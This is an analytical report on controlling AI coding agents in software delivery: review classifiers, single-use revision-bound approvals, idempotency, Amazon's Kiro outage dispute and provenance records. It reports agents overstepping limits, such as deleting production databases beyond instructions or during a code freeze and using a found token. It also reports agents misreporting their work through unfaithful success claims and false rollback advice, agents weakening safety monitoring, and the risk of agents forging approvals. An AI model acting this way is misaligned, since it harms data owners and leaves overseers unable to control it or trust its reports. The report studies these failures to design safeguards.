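Finding the fault also takes longer. With the same ten-minute tests, each run after merging would cover about 208 new changes. If one of them broke something, finding it by repeatedly halving the list would take up to eight more runs. Manji's algorithm checks the evidence at the moment of merging, but at Anthropic an auditor would need to focus on deployment.

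Few companies are under this kind of pressure. Anthropic expects others to reach similar limits within six to 12 months, but GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that code pushes on its service rose by only 50% in a year. GitLab sells software for managing code, so it has no obvious reason to understate the growth.

Base Power's *Merge, Don't Queue* describes how the energy company began running its slow end-to-end tests before merging, because no person can thoroughly review 200 pull requests a week. mabl handles a similar volume and still requires a person to approve every merge, but its 25 engineers can share the reviewing. Base Power's approach relies heavily on the tests, which is risky if agents write them after the code.

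### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

The team that develops Claude Code works in a separate repository, where failed tests still block a merge. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the code. Several agents look for bugs in each pull request, and others vote on whether the findings are real. A security review follows, and open findings from either review block the merge.

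A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the same article, gives the levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that a flag can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater | One |
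| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger human review of a change even when the first has assigned it the lowest level. After approval, the change goes through a merge queue. Anthropic's employees usually use new features before the public does, and the team can use a flag to turn off a faulty one without releasing new code.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but the total number of reverts could still have risen. If a team goes from 1,000 merges with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, reverts rise from 50 to 60. A revert rate can also leave out faults that the team handles by switching off a flag or writing another fix. Several practices were changing at once, so one cannot infer from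 these figures what would have happened with more human review.

The team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, which clearly departs from separation of duties. *AI in the PR review loop*, Anthropic's own teaching material, explains that separation of duties holds only if branch protection requires a person's approval, because GitHub can count a bot's approval. CC8.1 does not require two people, but a company that promises its customers separation of duties could not copy the lowest level without changing that promise.

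### Whether a person should still decide

Wang argues that asking whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. Human review was often superficial. Anthropic's customers had told the company that people only skimmed many pull requests. When Anthropic added agent reviewers to its own pull requests, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, as ITPro reported, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. Comments are a poor measure of defects prevented, but the rise suggests that people had been missing a lot. The software researcher Martin Monperrus goes further, arguing that inspection by agents will supersede human review.

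Agents from the same company may miss the same things. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, calls Anthropic's process good but objects that every automated reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one developer's records, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. They are a good reason to add a second reviewer from a different company, but they do not show that a person would have done better.

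Accountability gives a better reason to keep people involved. Smith observes that a reviewing tool cannot be fired and does not attend the meeting where a team works out what went wrong. The Claude Code team addresses this with a rule, "You land it, you own it", which makes a person responsible for a change without requiring a colleague to read it. The rule establishes whom to call when something breaks, but it does not ensure that this person can explain the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 46% of developers feared having to answer for code they did not fully understand or no longer felt was their own.

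Review also spreads knowledge through a team, which Wang acknowledges as its second purpose. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code. It also describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which no colleague could have followed as it happened. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody fully understands a large program written by people either. But in an emergency, someone needs to quickly understand the part that has failed, and a falling revert rate is weak evidence that anyone could.

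Requiring human approval at every step has its own weakness. Wu and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noted in 1983 that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching its failures. A reviewer who has approved 500 good changes in a row is poorly prepared to catch a bad one. This is a reason to give people fewer and harder decisions, as the Claude Code team does. Amazon, by contrast, has reportedly moved towards more human control by requiring senior engineers to sign off some changes.

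Much then depends on the classifier, which could treat the wholesaler's rate limiter as an addition that a flag can switch off and put it in the lowest group, even though the limiter can stop customers from placing orders. In the original story, a person approved the limiter but missed the flaw. Human approval would have helped only if the reviewer had known to ask how many servers there were.

Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, before its approval counts towards a merge. A team can use this period to compare the agent's decisions with those of careful reviewers, but a short trial can't rule out a low rate of bad approvals. Suppose the agent would have approved 300 changes and the reviewers find nothing seriously wrong with any of them. If 1% of its approvals were bad, it would have about a 5% chance of such a record, so the team could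 be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. That could still mean a bad change every ten days at a company merging ten changes a day, or 300 a day at one merging 30,000.

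## Approvals tied to one exact revision: the MewDesign release process

The Claude Code team lets low-risk changes merge without any human approval. The developers of MewDesign, a commercial AI design product, still have a person approve every plan and every test release. Each approval allows one action on one exact revision and works only once. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Loop Engineering* and report an audit of about 55 hours of its records. They all work for MewDesign, and the system's main designer also did the audit, so the paper is better evidence of how the process works than of how effective it is.

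### Five loops and their limits

MewDesign divides the work among five loops. A loop is an agent process that starts when a stated condition holds, does one kind of job and stops. The loops communicate through structured comments on GitHub issues and pull requests instead of private messages, so people can read every handoff and a restarted agent can continue without the earlier conversation.

The Planner turns a request into a numbered version of a plan, which it cannot approve itself. The Builder must wait for a person to approve that version and then stay within the plan's scope. It prepares two pull requests, one for the test environment and one for production. The Guardian reviews the code and records which revision it reviewed. It may not apply that review, or old test results, to a later revision.

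The Test Controller "locks" a revision by naming one commit as the candidate for a test release. It cannot release the candidate until a person has approved that commit. The fifth loop reconciles the records with the actual state of the work.

None of the five may merge into the production branch, release to customers, redirect traffic, cancel workflows, overwrite a branch's history or carry out destructive clean-ups. The ban on clean-ups probably matters most for reconciliation, because a branch that looks abandoned may hold the only copy of someone's work.

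MewDesign enforces some limits by withholding permissions, but others exist only as written instructions, many of them in "Skills", which are versioned files of procedures and prohibitions. Pang and colleagues did not measure attempts to bypass the limits, and the limits that rely on instructions may prove as weak as Bashi AI's did.

### The six parts of a loop's contract

Each loop has a contract with six parts. The wholesaler could write this one for a loop that releases its repaired rate limiter to a test environment:

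| Part | What it settles | The wholesaler's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | When the loop starts | A person has approved the locked revision |
| Context | What the agent reads | The ticket, the approved plan, the revision and its test results |
| Authority | What it may change | The test branch and the test servers, with no production credentials |
| Verifier | How it checks the result | All four test servers run the new revision, and 21 orders sent at once produce one refusal |
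| Stop condition | When it must stop | The checks pass, the revision changes, evidence is missing, or 15 minutes go by |
| Write-back | What it records | A comment giving the revision, the build, each result and the reason for stopping |

This verifier would have caught the original flaw, which gave each server its own bucket. When 21 orders are spread over four servers, each server gets only five or six, so none is refused. The verifier works only because its author knew that production has four servers and set up the test environment to match.

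The stop condition should also distinguish the ways a loop can end. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends named end states: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, and out of budget. Without them, people can mistake a stopped loop for a clean result, as happened with the healthcare operator's audit. MewDesign's loops stop when an approval is ambiguous, the revision has changed, a check is missing, or the running system does not match the intended version. Engineers call this failing closed, which means that a change does not proceed if the evidence is incomplete.

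### Six conditions for a valid approval

MewDesign treats an approval as a receipt that a loop uses up. Suppose person *p* approves an action on target *g* at revision *h*, with an expiry time *e*. Later, at time *t*, a loop asks to perform action *k*′ on target *g*′ at revision *h*′. The approval is valid only if

*p* ∈ *P*, *g*′ = *g*, *h*′ = *h*, *k*′ ∈ *K*, *u* = 0 and *t* ≤ *e*.

Here *P* is the set of people trusted to approve, *K* is the set of actions this approval permits, and *u* is the number of times a loop has used the approval. The formula is satisfied when a trusted person has approved this target, revision and action, and the approval is unused and still fresh. If any condition fails, the loop needs a new approval.

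At 13:00, an engineer at the wholesaler approves one release of revision A to the test servers, valid until 17:00. At 13:20, an agent corrects a spelling mistake in a comment and pushes revision B. When the release loop runs at 13:25, the person, target and action are correct, and the approval is unused and unexpired. But the approval is for A and the latest revision is now B, so the loop stops. The engineer approves B at 13:40 and the loop releases it. If someone resets the test servers at 15:00, the loop cannot release B again on the same approval, because that approval has already been used (*u* = 1).

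Even a spelling correction in a comment voids an approval, although it cannot change how the program runs. An exception for harmless edits would require someone to decide which edits are harmless, and in practice that might be the agent that made them, whereas comparing two hashes requires no judgement. *AppLooper* (2026), which describes another release process for agent-built software, uses the same rule.

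Tying approval to a whole commit also covers every file in the repository. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) explains that an approval tied to one file misses changes to other files that a deployment reads, though it stays valid after unrelated edits. Approving a commit does not cover some things outside the repository, such as cloud settings or the contents of a live database.

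Branch protection can already cancel an approval when the code changes, and GitHub can also dismiss it when the common starting point of the branch and its target brings in new changes. MewDesign's approvals also specify the permitted action, work only once and expire. These conditions matter when an agent can take several actions, because approval to put a revision on a test server should not also let the agent release it to customers. Tying each approval to one revision would have stopped the stack merges at Bashi AI, where, as Manji notes, approvals left on old revisions still appear as approvals.

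Even if a loop checks the revision before merging, somebody could push a new commit between the check and the merge. GitHub's merge command accepts the expected commit hash and fails with a "conflict" error if the branch has moved. A release script should always supply the hash, so that GitHub makes the comparison as part of the merge.

### Tests, deployment requests and running services

After a merge, the Test Controller follows the matching build and inspects the running system. It does not count an accepted deployment request as a release, even when the tests have passed and the service is healthy, because each of these signals supports a different claim.

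A passing test is evidence that a particular revision gave the expected results under the test's conditions. An accepted deployment request means only that the system will attempt the deployment. A passing health check shows that the service is responding, but not which revision it is running. Suppose revision B passes its tests and the deployment system accepts the request, but the build then fails. The old revision keeps running and passes every health check, so all three signals are good even though B never reached a server.

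GitHub's option to merge in the background can be similarly misleading. GitHub returns "accepted" after only basic checks, such as whether the pull request is open, and before it applies the branch protection rules, so the merge can still fail. An agent that treats "accepted" as "merged" would start the next step too early.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, measured this kind of gap on a live data-storage service with sites run by different operators. They gave agents based on seven models two tasks: copying a file to a named site, and deleting a file everywhere. A separate program, which the agents could not see, checked every three seconds, for up to 30 seconds, whether the requested result had appeared.

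The copy failed to appear in time in 23 of 56 copying runs with no added fault. Some failed because the model gave a site's everyday name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and stayed healthy, but nothing changed. In other runs, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer, so no copy could meet the deadline even if every call succeeded.

The researchers then let the independent program decide whether a task was complete. If the result was missing, the program directed a retry or a wait, depending on the apparent cause. All the copying and deletion tasks without an added fault eventually completed, and later observations never contradicted a completion the program had accepted. Tasks still unresolved under the added delay ended as "unverified". The program also had a separate verdict for when it could not read enough evidence, so a broken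 probe never counted as success.

The study covers two simple tasks. Orzechowski and colleagues also point out that the check guarantees only what its author wrote into it. For example, a check that a file is the right size would miss corrupted contents. The wholesaler would have the same problem if its check confirmed that all four servers run revision B but never sent them an order.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for such checks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which an agent inferred that something worked because it had finished a step or run a narrow check. It also describes an agent that raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

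In the release that Pang and colleagues describe in most detail, the Test Controller confirmed that the intended version was running, that the service had not restarted and that its public address responded. It found no serious errors in logs covering a limited period, and two end-to-end tests passed on the deployed system. The version check links the other results to the approved revision. Without it, the end-to-end tests could have passed on the old code. Checks on a running system can find faults that earlier checks cannot. *Agent Mesh* (2026), an account of another multi-agent platform, reports that such checks found three faults that no other check could reach.

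### Retries and duplicate effects

Agents often have to repeat a step because a connection failed or a session crashed, which makes the condition that an approval be unused harder to enforce than it looks. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent allowed to transfer $500 once, using a single-use token. The transfer succeeds but the reply gets lost, so the agent asks again and receives a new token for the same transfer. The agent uses each token only once but transfers $1,000 in total.

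The solution is to keep a lasting record of the person's decision and the number of uses it allows. Every token has to refer to that record, so a new token does not create a new permission. The system marks a use as "prepared" before acting and "committed" afterwards. If it crashes in between, it resumes the same use instead of starting another.

The record cannot stop the receiving service from carrying out the same request twice. To prevent that, the service needs an idempotency key, a unique label that stays the same on every retry. The service carries out the first request with a given key and returns the earlier result for any repeats.

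To help avoid duplicates, MewDesign's loops check whether a pull request or release already exists before creating one. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents avoid duplicates in 25,930 runs on simulated services for tasks such as billing, email and deployment. When the service had done the work and only the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once produced duplicates in just 0.5% of runs, because they checked, saw the result and did not retry.

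When the first request was still on its way, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent the request again, and both requests took effect. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because the agent saw an ordinary success and had no reason to investigate.

Li proves that better checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. A lost request and a delayed one can look identical to the agent. To finish the job when a request is lost, the agent must eventually send it again. It will also resend a delayed request if the delay is longer than the agent waits, causing a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few services do.

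Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, the duplicate rate across Li's tests fell from 28% to 4%, because agents nearly always used the keys. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task, so a company would rarely learn of duplicates from the agents.

Some steps in a release are safe to repeat. If a pull request has already merged, GitHub responds to a second background merge request by reporting the existing merge. Deploying the same code twice may also be harmless, but repeating a customer email or a database change can cause harm. A delayed request can also cause problems. If a request to deploy revision A arrives after revision B has gone live, it could put the old code back. An idempotency key would not prevent this, because it only stops the service from acting on the same request twice, and the service has not yet acted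 on this one. The deployment system would have to reject the request as out of date.

After an interruption, MewDesign's loops use GitHub, the test results and the running system to work out where they were. They also use leases, temporary claims that mark a job as taken. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that both mechanisms can fail. Two loops can find the same job free and claim it at nearly the same moment. A loop can also crash after deploying a revision but before writing the comment that records it, leaving its successor with an outdated record.

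One remedy is to record the intended action before taking it. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for every job it hands to another agent. If the reply gets lost, the system looks up the original entry and searches for its result. A missing reply alone never makes it send the job again. This prevents duplicates but can leave a job blocked when the outcome stays unclear.

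Pang and colleagues describe MewDesign's recovery mechanisms as implemented but untested for correctness. They did not deliberately interrupt its loops to see whether the loops recovered.

### The July 2026 audit

On 23 July 2026, shortly after MewDesign had moved to the five loops, the system's designer collected the structured comments from its GitHub repository. There were 50, all created between 20 and 22 July, on 26 issues and pull requests:

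| Type of record | Number |
|---|---|
| Plans | 14 |
| Work phases and leases | 17 |
| Reviews of a stated revision | 7 |
| Locks for a test release | 5 |
| Evidence from test releases | 7 |

Five pull requests reached the lock. Three went on to a test release, with evidence from the running system as well as the deployment request. The other two stopped before merging, which may have been the right result, so three out of five is not a success rate. Pang and colleagues conclude only that a lock did not force a change to go ahead.

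The comments are evidence that the handoffs took place where people could inspect them. They do not show how many times a loop ran without leaving a comment, and until the audit, loops could edit some status comments. Outsiders cannot check the counts because the repository is private. A separate configuration review found one automation whose actual owner did not match its stated responsibility, and the team kept it off until they corrected the mismatch.

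### A changed revision and a refusal

In the most detailed case in the audit, the Planner saved a plan at 05:17 UTC. At 05:59, someone replied with the required approval phrase and some extra text. The process did not accept the reply because it had to match the phrase exactly. A correct reply came at 08:03, and the Builder started work.

The strict wording added about two hours, but it guards against conditional approvals like the two at Bashi AI, where changes were merged with the condition unmet. It is safer for software to reject an approval with extra words than to try to interpret them, because they may contain a condition.

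The Guardian recorded its review at 11:40, and the Test Controller locked the revision at 12:42. A person approved that exact commit at 13:52, and the Test Controller had verified it on the running test system by 14:16. The process took 8 hours and 59 minutes. Two intervals made up nearly four of those hours, one from saving the plan to its valid approval and the other from the lock to the release approval. Nobody measured how much of that time people spent reading.

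At 14:59, further review of the production pull request led to a new commit. This voided the lock, the approval and the test evidence, which all belonged to the earlier revision. Two minutes later, there was a replacement pull request for the test environment.

When the Guardian inspected the pull request at 15:56, the required checks had passed but were out of date. GitHub tests a pull request by making a trial merge with its target branch. This trial merge still reflected an earlier state of the two branches, so the passing results did not apply to the combination now waiting to merge. The Guardian stopped, and people later controlled the merge themselves. Pang and colleagues do not count it as an automatic recovery.

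The design is meant to produce this behaviour, but it happened once. A process that caught only half of such cases would have had an even chance of catching this one. An ordinary GitHub setting that requires a branch to be up to date with its target before merging also gives part of the same protection.

### The cost of refusing

The audit had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the loops made MewDesign's software better or its releases safer than a simpler process would have. Two experiments with similar controls had mixed results.

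In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that can advance only on fresh evidence tied to the current state of the code. They injected faults and counted the runs in which faulty work passed the visible tests, failed hidden ones and was carried further. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a simple loop and in 2 of 1,800 with the gated one. A third version, with nearly the same computing budget, had 14 such runs. It included a reviewer, but the review could not stop the loop from advancing. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the review binding. The experiment used 24 tasks and one family of models.

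The *LoopSkill* results are much less favourable. The system checks that every report, review and file belongs to the current job, and rejects any that do not. With 30 minutes per task, it solved 7 of 19 software problems. A coding agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. None of the 19 *LoopSkill* runs reached the system's final confirmation, including the seven that produced a correct solution.

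These results are tentative. The researchers stopped the study early after seeing interim results, and the difference between *LoopSkill* and the version with a reviewer could be due to chance. The half-hour limit was also harsh for a process designed for long jobs, and MewDesign did complete three test releases. Even so, a gate that rejects everything would never accept bad evidence, so a count of refusals is of little use without a count of the good changes accepted. Zhao and colleagues suggest handing the bookkeeping to ordinary software so that the model can work on the code.

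MewDesign could test its own process in the same way. Pang and colleagues propose changing revisions, delaying test results, starting the same loop twice and sending ambiguous approvals. They would also measure how many decisions people have to make and how long those decisions take. They could also include harmless changes that ought to pass, because otherwise the tests wouldn't show whether the process also blocks changes it should allow.

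### Who wrote the approval

MewDesign's automation writes to GitHub through a person's account, so its records have the same gap as Bashi AI's. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this and analysed the type and order of the records rather than who wrote them.

This undermines the first condition for a valid approval, that it came from a trusted person. An agent with access to that account could post the exact phrase for the exact revision, and all six conditions would appear to hold. The strict wording would not prevent this, because an agent can reproduce a fixed phrase more reliably than a person can. Pang and colleagues report no such case. Like Bashi AI, MewDesign needs an approval account that agents cannot use.

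## An outage at Amazon and the dispute over its cause

MewDesign bars its agents from running destructive clean-ups or releasing software to customers. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, reportedly gave an agent much more freedom, and part of a live service went down in December 2025. Amazon acknowledges the outage but denies that the agent was at fault.

### Two accounts of the December outage

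The Financial Times published its account on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises it. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee, whom The Stack also quotes, told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". Several employees said this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools.

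Amazon replied publicly the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". By its account, someone had wrongly set up an AWS role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

The two accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence. It describes the interruption as brief without giving a duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the report of a second event at AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened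 elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides have possible motives for their accounts of the outage. Amazon sells Kiro to customers and had set its own staff a target of 80% weekly use. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Gizmodo reports that some engineers resented the pressure to use Kiro instead of rival tools.

### How both sides could be right

If the Financial Times account is accurate, Cost Explorer would have stayed up if the agent had not chosen to delete the environment, if the role had not allowed it, or if someone had stopped it. Amazon attributes the outage to the role, while the newspaper's sources emphasise the agent's choice and the lack of intervention.

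Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. That is true, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025. But some tools could still be riskier than others. If an engineer with this role would wrongly delete the environment in one of 10,000 repairs, and an agent in one of 500, the agent would make an outage 20 times as likely with the same misconfigured role. Amazon's statement gives no figures that would allow such a comparison.

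Four records would go a long way towards settling the matter:

| Record | Evidence of user error | Evidence of agent error |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The engineer asked for the environment to be rebuilt | The engineer asked for a small repair |
| Credential | The engineer gave the agent a role with too many permissions | The agent found and used a credential nobody had given it |
| Action log | A person typed the deletion command | The agent issued it |
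| Approval | The engineer clicked "allow" or had turned the requests off | The agent got round a required request |

The answers could easily be mixed, since an engineer might ask for a small repair, give the agent too broad a role and then click "allow" on a deletion. The exact wording of the instruction also matters. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

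Amazon's public explanation covers only part of the credential row. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon also posted an internal postmortem, which may contain the rest.

Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The engineer's role determines which commands AWS will accept, while Kiro's request lets a person refuse a command before it runs. A misconfigured role explains why AWS accepted a deletion, but not whether Kiro asked for permission. If it did, the engineer may have approved the deletion without looking closely, as many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they often did.

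### Inherited permissions and peer review

An agent that works through an engineer's role has all of that role's permissions. Engineers often have broad permissions because they cannot predict what they will need to repair, and their employer relies on them to know what to leave alone. An agent may not have that knowledge.

A safer design gives each session its own limits. If *E* is the set of actions the engineer may take and *T* is the set the task requires, inheritance gives the agent all of *E*. The session should get only *E* ∩ *T*, the actions in both sets. For a repair to Cost Explorer, *T* might include reading logs and restarting a server. The agent could not then have deleted the environment, even if someone had added that action to *E* by mistake. The drawback is that somebody has to define *T*, and the agent will get stuck whenever the definition is too narrow.

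Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If a colleague approves an engineer's access once and the agent inherits it, nobody else reviews a deletion before the agent carries it out. The rule would be much stronger if a colleague had to approve each risky action. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production at all.

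### The March outages and senior sign-off

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in a week. In one, shoppers lost access to checkout, prices and account details for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which had seen both versions.

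The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. In a second public statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The company also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

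Other outlets described a broader rule. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports temporary measures for about 335 retail systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers must get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. If these requirements apply whether or not an engineer used AI, Amazon could truthfully deny having a special rule for AI while requiring more approvals for many AI-assisted changes. That would explain much of the disagreement, though not the report about senior engineers.

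A rule based on the importance of the system is also easier to enforce than one based on whether AI was used. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer made the change by hand, nothing in the code would mark it as AI-assisted, and a rule requiring sign-off for AI-assisted changes would work only if the engineer mentioned the advice. The provenance record for such a change should include the engineer's question, the tool's answer and the wiki page behind it.

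Amazon nevertheless called the cause of this incident "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. As in December, Amazon named the control that failed to contain the mistake and played down the mistake's source. This emphasis is defensible for preventing outages, since better containment also limits mistakes made without AI, but it is less helpful to someone deciding how far to trust the tool's advice.

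### A deletion with a fuller account

A deletion in February 2026 is better documented, because Alexey Grigorev, who was responsible for the data, published an account of it. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Grigorev wrote as alexeyondata, describes how Claude Code deleted the database of the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. Nolan (2026) also interviewed Grigorev for *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*.

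Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, the configuration tool that mabl also uses. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the servers, databases and other resources it manages. Its "destroy" command normally deletes everything on that list. The deletion happened in four steps:

1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without copying the state file. When the agent ran Terraform, the tool had no record of the existing system and began creating duplicates.
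2. Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Grigorev then copied over the old Terraform folder. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev let it continue, and the command deleted the production database, network and servers.

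This account includes much of the detail missing from Amazon's. The agent went beyond its instruction, which covered only duplicates. Its access was broad enough to delete production systems, and Grigorev saw the announcement but did not object. "Agent error" and "user error" are therefore both accurate. Grigorev accepted the blame and admitted combining two projects against the agent's advice, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

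### Reversible actions and tested backups

The same "destroy" command could have been harmless if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Terraform can rebuild a deleted server from its configuration, but it cannot recreate students' homework. Whether an action can be undone depends on what it affects and what survives it, so a list of forbidden commands is a weak safeguard.

An agent may choose to delete and recreate an environment because engineers routinely replace broken servers with new ones built from the same settings. The accounts of the December outage mention no lost data, but rebuilding a service can leave customers without it for hours.

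Grigorev had relied on nightly backups, but the deletion also removed the visible ones. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Engineers judge backups partly by how long recovery takes and how much recent data is lost. The nightly backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so even a perfect restoration would have missed up to 21 hours of students' work.

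Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage and tests one every night. An automated process builds a new database from the latest backup, counts the rows in one table and keeps the copy until the next day. The healthcare operator's monitors lacked this kind of direct test. Grigorev's test could be stricter, because the count succeeds even if the table is empty. Comparing the count with the previous night's would reveal the missing rows.

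Providers can make deletion reversible. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how an agent deleted the production data of a customer of the hosting company Railway. The agent had found a token on the customer's computer that gave access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted data immediately.

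The customer was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent had been working on a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and now also delays the deletion of backups. The delay helps only if somebody notices in time, so a deletion should also alert a person.

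An agent that deletes data may also give wrong advice about recovering it. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change production. It told the user, Jason Lemkin, that rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

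Recovery can also destroy evidence. Replit's rollback covers the agent's conversation context as well as database changes, according to a description quoted in The Stack. A company should save the session's transcript before rolling anything back.

### Staged release and rollback

For ordinary code changes, a company can limit the damage with a staged release. It first puts the new version on a few servers or gives it to a few customers, and continues only if the results look good. Otherwise, it rolls back to the previous version. This is a standard way to stop one engineer's mistake from having the "broader impact" that Amazon described.

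Suppose the wholesaler handles 1,000 orders an hour and puts a new version on one of its four servers. A fault makes 2% of orders fail. In half an hour, the new version handles 125 orders, so about 2.5 fail instead of the ten expected if all four servers had the fault. The chance of seeing at least one failure among *n* orders, when a fraction *f* fail, is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The chance here is about 92%. If the fault affects only 0.2% of orders, the chance falls to 22%, and the wholesaler would need about six hours to reach 95%. An agent that continued the release after ten minutes without errors would have very little evidence that the release was safe. The minimum waiting time should therefore be a pipeline setting that the agent cannot change.

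A staged release can also miss faults that appear only when every server runs the new version. The wholesaler's original rate limiter would have correctly limited the orders reaching the first server. The excess would have become clear only when someone counted a customer's orders across all four servers.

Rollback works best when the old code can still use the current data. Engineers can keep rollback possible by leaving the irreversible step until last. To move delivery addresses to a new database table, the wholesaler could first create the table and copy the addresses into it. It could then save every new address in both tables, switch its programs to reading from the new one and watch for problems. It can return to the old code until it deletes the old table. The deletion should have its own approval, supported by a count of the rows it will remove and a recent test of the backup.

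A staged software release might not have prevented the deletion the Financial Times described, because an agent with sufficient permissions can act directly on a running environment. Terraform can give such actions the kind of preview that Wu and colleagues propose. It can save a plan that lists every resource it will delete, and it will not apply the plan if the state file has changed since the plan was saved. If Grigorev had approved a saved plan covering only the duplicates, replacing the state file would have invalidated that plan.

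Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally. A company with hundreds of agents could not do this for every action, but it could do it for only the actions it cannot undo.

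## A signed record that links agent sessions to a change

Outsiders cannot determine who was at fault in Amazon's December outage because they have not seen the agent's instructions, its commands or the approvals it received. A company investigating its own software can have the same problem if nothing links the agent session's log to the change. Kainan and Hershman propose Agentic Process Evidence, a signed record that names the agent sessions behind each commit.

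### What existing records prove

Git fills in the author line of each commit by copying the name and email address from the settings on the computer that makes the commit, and anyone can edit those settings. An agent on a developer's laptop will usually commit under the developer's name.

Some agents add a co-author label, a line in the commit message that names the agent. The label is fair evidence that an agent took part, since people have little reason to fake one. But developers can switch it off or delete it, so a missing label is very weak evidence that no agent was involved. Most of the pull requests that Manji associated with agents at Bashi AI had neither this label nor any other marker.

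A signed commit is harder to fake. The signer uses a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed this exact revision, because any later change to the commit makes the check fail. If an agent can use the developer's key, its commits will carry the developer's valid signature. Copilot's commits avoid this problem and also link to the session log, but they cover only Copilot's work.

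A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so a company can find every product containing a vulnerable library. The wholesaler's rate limiter uses no new library, so its bill of materials would be identical before and after the change. Adding the model's name to the list would not help much because, as Kainan and Hershman point out, the list would still not show which session made the change or whether a person reviewed it.

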